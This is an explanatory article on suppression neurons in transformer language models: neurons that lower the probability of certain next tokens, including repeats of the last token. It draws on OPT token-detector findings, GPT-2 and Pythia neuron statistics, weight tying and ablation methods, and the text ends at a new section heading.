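# Neurons that suppress improbable next tokens, including repeats of the last token

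## What does it mean for a neuron to make a token less likely?

A suppression neuron is a unit inside a language model that lowers the probability of particular next tokens. A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers used to describe a neuron mainly by the tokens it makes more likely. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, also looked at the tokens neurons make less likely, and found neurons in Meta's OPT models that suppress the token the model has just read. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, reported neurons that suppress a whole class of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050 or all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

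### One prediction from start to finish

Suppose a language model is given the text "She opened the door and saw the" and has to predict the next token. The model is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The numbers in this example are for GPT-2 medium, a small transformer with 24 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The model first looks up the embedding of "the", a learned vector of 1,024 numbers. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the position in the text.) The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Its value at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

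Each of the 24 layers makes two additions. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions, for instance that there is a door and that somebody has opened it. Then an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"; many authors write "feed-forward layer") transforms what has gathered at this one position, without reference to any other. After the last layer, $L$, the residual stream holds

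$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. Every term in the sum is an addition. A layer that is to remove something from the stream can do so only by adding its negative, and as Elhage and colleagues note, whatever a layer has written stays there until another layer deletes it.

The final layer norm rescales the final vector by subtracting the mean of its 1,024 entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, then converts the result into one logit per vocabulary token. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Each token has its own row in $W_U$, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the normalised vector. The logit is large when the two point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions.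 GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, while other models, such as the Pythia family, learn a separate matrix for each.

Last comes the softmax, which gives token $i$ with logit $z_i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax denominator is the same for every token. If one logit falls, the denominator shrinks and every other token becomes more probable, even though the other logits haven't changed.

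### What a single neuron adds

An MLP layer in GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 neurons, which makes 98,304 in the whole model. Each neuron has an input weight vector $w_{in}$, an output weight vector $w_{out}$ and a bias $b$. It does two things:

$$\text{activation} = \sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{output} = \text{activation} \times w_{out}.$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual stream at the current position. The dot product with $w_{in}$ measures how strongly the stream points in the one direction to which this neuron responds. The function $\sigma$ then cuts off low values. In the OPT models it is the ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. In GPT-2 it is the GELU, a smoother curve that dips to about −0.17 and otherwise behaves much the same. So the activation is either close to zero, and the neuron adds next to nothing, or it is positive, and the neuron adds that multiple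 of $w_{out}$ to the stream. (Many newer models, Llama 3 among them, use gated neurons, which read two directions and multiply the results.)

The direction of $w_{out}$ never changes once training has ended. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix therefore gives a fixed profile of the neuron, its logit effect:

$$\text{logit effect} = W_U \, w_{out}.$$

The result is a list of 50,257 numbers, one for each token, estimating how much that token's logit changes per unit of the neuron's activation. For most neurons the list shows no obvious pattern. A suppression neuron has strongly negative entries for a small set of related tokens and entries close to zero for the rest, while a prediction neuron's large entries are positive.

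Researchers can compute a neuron's logit effect without running the model, which is much of its appeal. The calculation describes how the neuron changes the logits when it fires, so it doesn't show when the neuron fires, how strongly, or whether anything else in the network cancels the change.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens assigns logits to the token after "saw the". A neuron has activation 2. Its logit effect per unit of activation is −2 on the token "the" and 0 on the other three, so it changes the logit of "the" by 2 × (−2) = −4.

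| Next token | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Logit with the neuron | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.29 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.34 |
| the | 2.5 | 0.49 | −1.5 | 0.02 |
| of | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.08 |

The neuron changes the model's most likely next token from a repeated "the" to "cat", although it carries no information about cats. It lowers the probability of "the" by 0.47, and the softmax distributes this among the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already had, so "cat" remains about 1.65 times as probable as "dog".

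During training, the loss on a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, measured in nats. If "cat" is correct, the neuron cuts the loss from 1.22 to 0.57. If the text does say "the the", as in a stammer or an essay on typing errors, the neuron raises the loss from 0.72 to 4.07. An effect this large lowers the average loss only if the neuron seldom fires when the repeat is correct.

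The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so in a vocabulary of just "the", "cat", "dog" and "of", lowering "the" by 4 gives exactly the same probabilities as raising the other three by 4 each. "Suppression" therefore means that a neuron lowers the logits of a few tokens relative to the many others. Gurnee and colleagues first centre the unembedding matrix by subtracting its average over the vocabulary, so a neuron that shifts all logits equally has a measured effect of zero.

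The example ignores the final layer norm, which in a real model also divides the neuron's contribution by the standard deviation. If the divisor were 2, and the logits without the neuron were the same as before, "the" would fall by 2 instead of 4, and "cat" would reach only 0.51. The divisor also depends on the neuron's output, because that output is part of the vector being normalized.

This causes little trouble when adding up the contributions to a finished prediction. The divisor is then a known number, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that the gap between two logits is exactly the sum of the contributions of the embedding, each attention head and each MLP layer, divided by that number. The same method in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) came within 0.04 of a true gap of 4.31 logits. Removing a neuron is different because it also changes the divisor.

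### Why the reading suits late layers better than early ones

For a neuron in the last MLP layer, only the layer norm and the unembedding come between its output and the logits, so $W_U w_{out}$ describes nearly all of its effect on them. A neuron in the third layer of GPT-2 medium has 21 layers above it. Each of them reads a stream that includes the neuron's output, and may amplify that output, reverse it, or use it for something unrelated to the next token's identity. For this neuron, $W_U w_{out}$ describes only the direct effect on the logits.

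Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from a related technique, the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It multiplies the entire residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model stopped there. In GPT-2, the middle layers gave sensible guesses and the earliest ones sometimes gave nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens has a systematic bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, partly because the representation drifts from one layer to the next. The tuned lens corrects for this drift with a learned translation for each layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses in a 12-layer model over 204,800 tokens. After the first layer, the logit lens ranked the correct token first 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. The figures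 were 10.8% and 19.0% after the seventh layer, 34.4% and 37.3% after the eleventh, and 39.0% for both after the last.

These measurements concern the whole stream, so they bear on single neurons only indirectly. But the same error can arise for single components, for the same reason, and it can be worse. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that when a component acts mainly through later components, multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix picks up a side effect and produces an illusory interpretation. For example, an early neuron may mainly change which earlier words a later attention head attends to.

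One remedy is to estimate what the later layers do to a vector on average, and apply that transformation before unembedding. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) does this for each layer by averaging, over a thousand prompts, the first-order effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer. The readouts from roughly the first third of the model were still mostly uninterpretable.

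A strongly negative entry in a neuron's logit effect means different things at different depths. In the last few layers, it is good evidence that the neuron lowers the token's probability when it fires. In an early layer, it may mean that the neuron removes remaining information about the word the model has just read from the residual stream, without directly affecting the prediction. The neurons that Voita and colleagues examined are in the first half of the network.

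### Taking a neuron out

The way to find out what a neuron does in a running model is to intervene on it. Ablation is the removal of a component's contribution, to see what changes. In practice an experimenter replaces the neuron's activation with some reference value, and has to choose one. Zero ablation sets it to zero. In the example this restores the logit of "the" to 2.5 and the probability of "cat" to 0.29. But zero is an arbitrary value for a network that may never have met it in that place, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges, and the alternatives include:

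- mean ablation, which substitutes the neuron's average activation over some body of text;
- resample ablation, which substitutes its activation on a different, usually altered, input;
- optimal ablation, which substitutes whatever constant keeps the model's loss lowest.

If the neuron in the example has an average activation of 0.5, mean ablation leaves "the" at 1.5 and "cat" at 0.43, so the neuron looks about half as important as it does under zero ablation.

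In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate a necessity score from such results. The score is one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If performance is measured by the probability of "cat", zero ablation gives a score of 1 − 0.29/0.56, or about 0.48. They recommend comparing any such score with the effect of ablating the same number of random components, because removing almost anything from a network does some damage.

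Ordinary ablation measures a neuron's total effect, including how later layers respond to its removal. A narrower version removes the neuron's output from the input of only one later component. Gurnee and colleagues used this version to test whether particular neurons turn off particular attention heads.

### Two kinds of suppression, and a rule that is neither

A neuron that suppresses repeats of the last token fires when that token is, for example, "school". Its output vector points away from "school" and its variants, which makes them less likely to come next.

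A neuron can also suppress a group of tokens whether or not any of them have appeared in the text. For example, a neuron that makes opening parentheses less likely can fire after any word, even if the text so far contains no parentheses.

A suppression neuron differs from a repetition penalty, which is code outside the network that programmers use to reduce repetition in generated text. The penalty lowers the finished logits of tokens that have already appeared, with the same strength in every context, at a setting that a person picks. A suppression neuron gets its weights from training, and its strength varies with the context. It also keeps no list of past tokens, so the parenthesis neuron lowers the logit of the first parenthesis in a document as readily as that of the tenth.

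## What stops a model from repeating the token it has just read?

People seldom write the same word twice running, and a language model trained on their writing learns to give the repeat a low probability. In many transformers the arithmetic starts with the opposite bias. The residual stream begins as the embedding of the current token. Where one matrix serves both to embed and to unembed, the embedding $e_x$ of the current token $x$ meets itself again at the end, and the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, which is never negative. Let $u_k$ stand for everything else that enters the stream and $s$ for the divisor in the final layer norm. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, the logit for a repeat is

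$$\text{logit}(x \mid x) = \frac{1}{s}\left(|e_x|^2 + e_x \cdot \sum_k u_k\right).$$

Suppose the embedding of "the" has length 3, so it scores 9 against itself. A token with an equally long embedding at 60 degrees to it scores 4.5. If the embedding of "the" went straight to the unembedding with a divisor of 1, "the" would be about 90 times as probable as that other token. Only a token with a longer vector pointing in a similar direction could score higher.

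Elhage and colleagues describe this direct route from embedding to unembedding by way of a "zero-layer" transformer, a model with nothing in between. The best such a model can do is to learn which token tends to follow which. The same route exists in every transformer, where it helps with pairs that no general rule predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". With a shared matrix, though, even this modest job is partly impossible. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

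$$\left(|e_a|^2 - e_a \cdot e_b\right) + \left(|e_b|^2 - e_a \cdot e_b\right) = |e_a - e_b|^2 \ge 0.$$

The first bracket is how far the model favours $a$ over $b$ after reading $a$, and the second is how far it favours $b$ over $a$ after reading $b$. They can't both be negative. So if the direct route sensibly puts "the" 6 logits ahead of "of" after "of", it must also put "the" at least 6 logits ahead of "of" after "the". Unless the layers in between remove the embedding or outweigh it, the model will tend to repeat its input.

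### Which models share the matrix

Weight tying, which uses one matrix for both the input and output of a model, saves many parameters in small models. The smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters, and its two separate matrices account for more than 73% of them, according to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. Large models save proportionally less, and their developers now often keep the matrices separate.

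*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) lists GPT-2 and OPT as tied and Pythia as untied. Hugging Face, where Voita's group got its OPT weights, also turns tying on by default for OPT. The details for Llama and Gemma come from *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025), and those for OLMo and Qwen3 come from Lopardo's group.

| Family | One shared matrix | Two separate matrices |
|---|---|---|
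| GPT-2 | all sizes | none |
| OPT | the default | none |
| Pythia | none | all sizes |
| OLMo | OLMo-1B (February 2024) | OLMo-1B-0724, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Gemma (first three generations) | all sizes | none |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and above |

In the untied models, the direct route does little to encourage repeats. Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's input vector and its own output vector, which averages 0.012 in OLMo-1B-0724 and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. In a tied model it is 1 for every token because the two vectors are the same. An average near zero may hide large positive and negative values for particular tokens, but the embedding does not favour repeats in general. An untied model could even learn a negative value for "the" and so discourage "the the" without using a neuron.

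Tying also changes the input to the first layers. Lopardo's group compared the shared matrix of OLMo-1B with the two separate matrices of OLMo-1B-0724, after fitting a linear map between them. The shared matrix resembled the untied output matrix (average cosine 0.719) more than the untied input matrix (0.525), because the output end produces stronger gradients early in training. Consistent with this, the tuned lens readout at the model's input was about 9.2 bits away from the final prediction in the tied model, compared with 7.0 bits in the untied one. The two models trained on different versions of the same dataset, so tying may not explain the whole gap. The first layers of a tied model seem to receive a vector that describes the current token mostly as a candidate for the next position, and they have to turn it into something else.

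### Token detectors in OPT

The best-known evidence that neurons help prevent this repetition comes from the OPT language models. Their neurons use ReLU, so Voita and colleagues only had to record whether each neuron fired at each position. They tested models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 5 million tokens of Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News, Reddit and code.

They were looking for token detectors, neurons that fire if and only if the current token is one of a few specific tokens, whatever came before it. Their test has three steps:

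1. Take the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of all firings.
2. For each of those tokens, check that the neuron fires at least 95% of the times the token occurs, and discard the tokens that fail.
3. Keep the neuron if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its firings.

A neuron that fires on "school" only after "high" would fail the second step. One that fires on "school" and on several hundred other nouns would fail the first. (They left the marker that opens each text out of the count, because it causes most of the firings of many neurons.)

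In the 66B model, 5,351 neurons pass the test. Each usually responds to variants of a single word, with and without a capital, a leading space or an ending. All of them are in the first half of the network, the only part searched. In some layers of that half, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a larger sample of 20 million tokens. Each layer has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but these are mostly tokens that earlier layers missed, so together the layers cover over 10,000. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so no neuron passes the test for most of them.

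Voita's group then computed each detector's logit effect and looked at both ends of the list. Three examples from the 66B model:

| Layer | Fires on | Tokens it raises most | Tokens it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "title", "titles", "Title" | "holder", "holders", "Shot", "sponsor" | "title" (−0.09), "titles" (−0.07) |
| 5 | "weather", "Weather" | "patterns", "conditions", "pattern" | "weather" (−0.07), "bart" and "antry" (−0.08) |
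| 10 | "school", "schools", "schooling" | "girl", "boy", "House", "district" | "School" and "SCHOOL" (−0.15), "schools" (−0.14) |

As earlier work on these layers would suggest, the raised tokens complete common phrases, as in "title holder", "weather patterns" and "school district". More surprisingly, for more than 80% of the detectors, the same output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron, meaning it has a negative projection on them. A random vector would have a negative projection on a given token about half the time, so 80% is a real tendency, though far from a rule.

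The examples also don't fit neatly with the idea that these neurons suppress only the last token. The weather neuron's lowest entries are two unrelated fragments. Another detector in layer 10 fires on "he", "him" and "himself", but the lowest tokens on its list are spellings of "his", which don't trigger it. This makes grammatical sense, since "he his" is almost as rare as "he he", and it suggests that the neuron lowers a small family of related words together.

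The 350M OPT model is an exception in that it has no dead neurons and its neurons don't specialise in a few tokens the way those of the other sizes do. It is also the only one that applies layer norm after each attention and MLP block instead of before. If token detectors keep OPT models from repeating the token they have just read, the 350M model should repeat tokens this way more often than OPT models of similar size. This is easy to check because the weights are public, but Voita's group didn't measure it.

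### Buried or removed

Earlier work had already shown that a transformer gradually loses track of the current token. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) followed token identity through the layers of three models trained for different tasks, using 1,000 occurrences of each word. In the translation model and the language model, the vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" gradually mixed together across layers. In a model trained to restore masked words, the four became easier to tell apart. The paper's explanation is that the training objective determines what a network forgets, which is consistent with an older finding that untrained recurrent networks preserve token identity better than trained ones.

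*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) shows the same fading in Llama-2-7b. The paper uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained here to identify a token from the model's internal vectors. On 273,000 tokens of held-out text, probes for the current and previous tokens became steadily less accurate at deeper layers, while probes for the next token became more accurate.

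Neither result shows how the information is lost. Voita and colleagues argue that detectors explicitly subtract the original embedding from the stream, and they believed this to be the first known example of a mechanism specialised in removing information from it. They set out to correct the view that the embedding is only "buried". On that view, each layer adds vectors that are useful for predicting the next token, so the stream vector grows longer, the divisor $s$ grows with it, and the embedding becomes a small part of a large sum without ever being subtracted.

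The two routes may give the same final probabilities, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. But a later layer can still pick a buried embedding out of the residual stream, whereas subtracting the embedding frees its direction for other uses.

The weights do support some explicit removal. How much is a different matter. To cancel the self-score completely, a detector with activation $a$ and output vector $w_{out}$ would need

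$$a \, (w_{out} \cdot e_x) = -|e_x|^2,$$

and the projections in the table are per unit of activation, so they leave the left-hand side open. Because the last logit is a sum, one could work out exactly what part of the fall in the self-score comes from detectors, what part from attention, and what part from the other neurons. This takes one pass through the model and no ablation. The published result is about the direction of the detectors' output and doesn't include that sum. Nor can detectors be the whole story for the tokens that have none.

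### Neurons that write against what they read

In a tied model, a neuron that fires on "school" and lowers the logit of "school" has input and output weights that point in roughly opposite directions. The model uses the same vector $e_x$ to embed and unembed the token, so the input weights have to align with $e_x$ and the output weights have to oppose it.

The effect of such weights takes two lines of algebra. Let the stream have a component $c$ along some unit direction $d$, and let a ReLU neuron with no bias read $\alpha d$ and write $-\beta d$. When $c$ is positive the neuron adds $-\alpha\beta c$ along $d$, so the component becomes

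$$c' = c\,(1 - \alpha\beta).$$

The neuron removes the component $c$ entirely if $\alpha\beta = 1$, and only part of it if the product is smaller. It does not activate when $c$ is negative, so removing both positive and negative components takes a second neuron with the opposite input and output directions. If the neuron has a negative bias $-\tau$ and $\alpha\beta = 1$, it acts only when $c$ exceeds $\tau/\alpha$, and it reduces the component to that value.

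Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that some neurons delete information from the residual stream. A single MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one, and so do those in later layers. With so many neurons sharing so few dimensions, a network would benefit from deleting information it no longer needs. They had seen "hints" of this: neurons whose input and output weights have a very negative cosine similarity, and attention heads that mostly attend to the current token and write back something like its negative. They added that the deletion might happen only in some contexts, as it does with the limiter. They made the suggestion in passing, in a paper mostly about models without MLP layers, and didn't test it.

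Gurnee and colleagues later found the same pattern while looking for something else. For each neuron in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, they compared how often it fires with the cosine between its input and output weights. Almost all the neurons that fire very often have nearly opposed weights, and most of them are in the first quarter of the network. The cosine seems to stop at about −0.8 (and +0.8). At −0.8, 64% of the output's squared length lies against the direction the neuron read and the other 36% lies in other directions, so even the most opposed neurons do more than delete what they read. The paper lists this result among findings it could not fully explain.

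This finding only partly fits the OPT result. A token detector for "school" is silent on nearly every token, while these neurons fire on a large share of them. Whatever they subtract must be common to many tokens, so it is very unlikely to be the identity of one word. They also appear in Pythia-160M, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the self-score can't be the only reason for them. Gurnee's group also found that these neurons seldom have a counterpart that fires on the same inputs in a copy of the model trained from a different random start. That would make sense if they removed unneeded information specific to each network, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. Later work on newer models calls neurons that detect a direction and write against it "depletion neurons".

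In GPT-2, the same paper found that the most common kind of neuron to recur across retrained models fires on one particular word or word piece. These token detectors are mainly in the first two layers, often in groups of near-duplicates that differ in how they treat "on", "On" and "on" inside a longer word. Gurnee's group interpreted them as an extension of the embedding, adding detail about the token that doesn't fit in a single vector. This differs from removing the token, but the two readings needn't conflict. A neuron's output vector can both suppress the token as a candidate for the next position and add other facts about it, which would be useful in a tied model if its embedding is shaped mainly for output. We would need to examine the output weights of GPT-2's detectors to know whether they suppress their trigger tokens as OPT's do.

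### Clearing the stream or preventing a doubled word

Voita and colleagues drew their conclusion from the detectors' weights and firing patterns, without switching any detectors off. They claim that these neurons remove information about the current token. Stopping the model from writing "school school" is a separate function, and a network could need one without the other.

In one case reported in *Token Erasure*, clearing the current token's identity seems to serve a purpose unrelated to preventing repeats. Probes lost that identity most sharply at the last token of a multi-token name, and less so at its first and middle tokens. Once a model has assembled the pieces of a name, it has little further use for the last piece. *Token Erasure* proposes that the erasure marks the point where the network treats the name as one item of an unwritten vocabulary.

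Suppressing a repeated token reduces the model's loss noticeably only while the repeat still has noticeable probability. If a model gives the repeat a probability of $\varepsilon$ and the repeat never comes, this adds about $\varepsilon$ nats of loss at each position. Cutting that probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by roughly 0.009 nats, the next tenfold cut lowers it by a tenth as much, and after that there is almost no loss left for training to remove. So if other parts of the model already hold the repeat at one in a hundred thousand, a detector that lowers it further is not useful as a suppressor, however negative its logit effect.

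An experiment can distinguish the two by blocking the neuron's output from different components that receive it. Both interventions use positions where the current token triggers the detector.

| What the experimenter removes | Expected if the neuron prevents doubled words | Expected if it clears used information |
|---|---|---|
| its output from the final logits only | the repeat becomes a likely next token | the repeat's logit rises, but its probability stays negligible |
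| its output from the inputs of later layers only | little change | predictions of other tokens get worse, and probes in later layers recover the current token more easily |

The first intervention will raise the repeated token's logit whatever the neuron's function is. To find out whether the increase is large enough to change what the model writes, the experimenter should also let the model generate text and count doubled words.

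A detector is silent on nearly all tokens, so its average activation is close to zero, and zero ablation and mean ablation give nearly the same result. Later layers are a harder problem because they can compensate for the ablation. If a later layer subtracts whatever remains of the embedding, it would subtract more when the detector is switched off. The final probabilities would hardly change, and the experimenter might conclude that the detector does nothing. The two narrower interventions reduce this risk somewhat, as does switching off every detector for a word at once and using equally active neurons from the same layers as a control group.

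Text with real repeats, such as "had had", "that that" and "bye bye", would give a further check. If a neuron's function is to prevent doubled words, it must make the model worse at predicting these repeats, so switching it off should lower the loss on them and raise it elsewhere. Switching off a neuron that only clears space would not produce this pattern.

Untied models allow the clearest test, which needs only the weights. In OPT, a token's embedding and the direction that raises its logit are the same, so a neuron that opposes one also opposes the other. In Pythia the two directions are nearly at right angles on average, so a neuron can oppose one without opposing the other. If token detectors in Pythia mostly oppose the input vector of their trigger token, they are removing that token from the residual stream, and if they mostly oppose its output vector, they are making a repeat less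 likely. A mixture would show how much of the 80% in OPT comes from the two directions being the same.

### The nearest interventions

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that switches off neurons opposing the last token and then counts doubled words. No intervention seems to have shown, in any model, that a late-layer neuron lowers the chance of repeating the last token. The late suppression neurons that Gurnee's group found in GPT-2 act on groups of tokens such as years, regardless of which token came last. The evidence for neurons that oppose the token just read is the set of OPT detectors, which are all in the first half of the network.

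A few experiments have tested related behavior. Yan and Jia (*Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, 2025) studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list three cities of a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor without repeating one. Using only the lists that the models got right, they found that MLP layers first raise the logits of all the possible answers, and that from about layer 28 both attention and MLP layers lower the logits of answers already given. When they blocked attention from the final position to the earlier answers, the late MLP layers lowered those answers' logits less, so part of the MLP layers' suppression depends on information that attention carries from them.

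These are whole MLP layers, and the tokens they suppress are several places back, before a comma or a list number. An MLP layer can suppress an earlier answer only if attention has brought it to the current position. The last token is already in the residual stream there, so a single early neuron can suppress it without help from the rest of the network. The measurement relies on the logit lens, whose limits Yan and Jia acknowledge.

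Most single-neuron interventions in this area target neurons that promote repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024), for instance, reduces repetition by switching such neurons off. The closest thing to a neuron that suppresses repetition comes from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), which studies Google's Gemma 4 models. It scores individual neurons in selected layers by whether setting them to zero would raise the probability of the token that continues a loop, and calls those that would "anti-loop" neurons. In the 26B model, it tested whole layers instead, and zeroing the MLP output of layer 26 raised that token's probability by 0.143. In a loop made of a phrase or a list entry, the token that continues the loop is usually not the one the model has just read, so a late MLP layer with this effect would be suppressing the last token itself only when the loop is a single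 token repeated.

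## How are neurons that push down groups of tokens found?

Voita and colleagues found token detectors by recording when neurons fire. This method is less helpful for finding a neuron that lowers the logits of all opening brackets, because such a neuron may fire after almost any word. Gurnee and colleagues instead started with each neuron's logit effects. GPT-2 medium has about 4.9 billion of these, too many to read, so they summarised each neuron's effects with a few statistics that describe the shape of their distribution.

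### Variance, skew and kurtosis

The procedure uses only the weights:

1. Remove the parts of the weights that can't change the model's output, such as a shift of all logits by the same amount.
2. For each neuron, compute the cosine between its output vector and every token's row in the unembedding matrix. This is the logit effect divided by the lengths of both vectors, so a token with an unusually long row doesn't dominate the list.
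3. Compute the variance, skew and kurtosis of the 50,257 values.
4. Among neurons with a kurtosis above 10, look at the sign of the skew. A positive skew marks a prediction neuron and a negative skew marks a suppression neuron. A high variance marks a partition neuron, which raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest.

If a neuron's $N$ values $x_i$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

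$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

Skew is negative when the longer tail is on the low side. Kurtosis is large when a few extreme values account for most of the spread. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

Suppose a neuron has an effect of −1 on 100 tokens and 0 on the other 50,157. The mean effect is −0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.045, so each of the 100 tokens lies about 22.4 standard deviations below the mean. The cube of −22.4 is about −11,200, and the fourth power is about 252,000. The 100 tokens are 0.2% of the vocabulary, and the others are so close to the mean that they add almost nothing to the averages. Taking 0.2% of each figure therefore gives a skew of about −22 and a kurtosis of about 500.

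The same arithmetic for other made-up neurons gives:

| Logit effect | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 on 100 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.002 | −22 | 501 |
| +1 on 100 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.002 | +22 | 501 |
| +0.5 on half the vocabulary, −0.5 on the other half | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| random and normally distributed, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 on 100 tokens, plus random effects of standard deviation 0.1 on every token | 0.012 | −1.5 | 17 |
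| −1 on 100 tokens, plus random effects of standard deviation 0.2 on every token | 0.042 | −0.2 | 4 |
| −1 on 5,000 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.09 | −2.7 | 8 |

The neuron that splits the vocabulary in half has no skew and the lowest kurtosis any list can have, which is why partition neurons need the variance to show up at all. (At the other extreme, a very low variance marks neurons that barely change the relative logits, among them the entropy neurons, which make the whole distribution flatter or sharper.)

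Skew and kurtosis pick out neurons whose effect concentrates on a few tokens, however weak that effect is. A neuron with an effect of −0.01 on the 100 tokens scores the same as one with an effect of −1.

### Brackets, years and leading spaces

A skew of −22 doesn't reveal which tokens a neuron lowers. For that, Gurnee's group wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which asks a yes-or-no question about a token, such as whether it contains a digit or is all in capitals. The score is the share of the variance in the neuron's effects that the answer explains:

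$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{no}} + \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens for which the answer is yes, and $\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{no}}$ are the variances within the two groups. A question that picks out exactly the 100 tokens of the clean example scores 1. With random effects of standard deviation 0.1 on every token, the same question scores 0.17, so a neuron with a strong effect on a small group can still have a low score.

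They first ran these tests on neurons that recur across retrained models and noticed the same few shapes kept coming up. They then used the statistics to look for those shapes in every neuron.

Besides the suppression neurons for opening parentheses and for years, the paper plots a prediction neuron that makes the same years more likely. Other late neurons act on single-digit numbers or on second-person pronouns. The paper's partition neuron makes tokens that begin with a space more likely and other tokens less likely. In GPT-2 a leading space usually means a new word, so this neuron shifts the odds between starting a word and continuing the current one.

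Many of these neurons act on the same tokens as other neurons. For example, GPT-2 medium has several neurons that act on years, some promoting them and some suppressing them. It is odd for one network to contain both kinds, since two opposing neurons cancel out if they fire together at equal strength.

### Where in the network they are

Gurnee and colleagues ran the procedure on five versions of GPT-2 medium that Stanford researchers had trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the middle of the network, but at the very end the balance changes abruptly and suppression neurons greatly outnumber them. This pattern is very similar in all five models, so it isn't an accident of one training run.

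Repeating the analysis on five untied Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, gave largely the same results. This was done to check whether the findings were an effect of GPT-2's weight tying.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the count to 11 models by adding Microsoft's Phi family. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, peak about 85% of the way through the layers (around layer 20 of 24), and then decline. Suppression neurons are densest in the final layers of every model. The Phi models have the most of both, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer, five to eight times the density in GPT-2 and three to seven times that in Pythia. The reason for this gap is unknown. The paper uses the same classification as the original study and shares an author with it, so its result supports the pattern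 across models but doesn't test the definition.

The method may partly explain why prediction neurons seem to appear at the halfway point, since that is where the logit effect starts to describe a neuron well. The method is less likely to explain the switch at the end, because the logit effect is most reliable in the last layers and the statistics treat positive and negative effects alike.

Looped models apply the same block of layers several times before they produce a token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in several of these models and found that the distribution over depth tends to mirror that of ordinary models. Most looped models have a few extra layers after the loop that run only once, and both kinds of neuron tend to be there. In ByteDance's Ouro, all 24 layers repeat,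 four times in the standard setting, so its prediction and suppression neurons are inside the repeated block.

This makes their role in Ouro harder to interpret. On the fourth pass, the last layer feeds the unembedding directly, as it would in GPT-2. On the first pass, its output still has 72 layer applications ahead of it, so the logit effect describes its neurons no better than it describes early neurons in other models. Blayney and colleagues also found that the early layers in Ouro's later passes convert the residual stream out of the form suited to next-token prediction. Because every pass uses the same weights, a count based on weights can't show whether the suppression neurons are active on all four passes or mainly on the last. That would require recording their activations.

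### Do separately trained models learn the same neurons?

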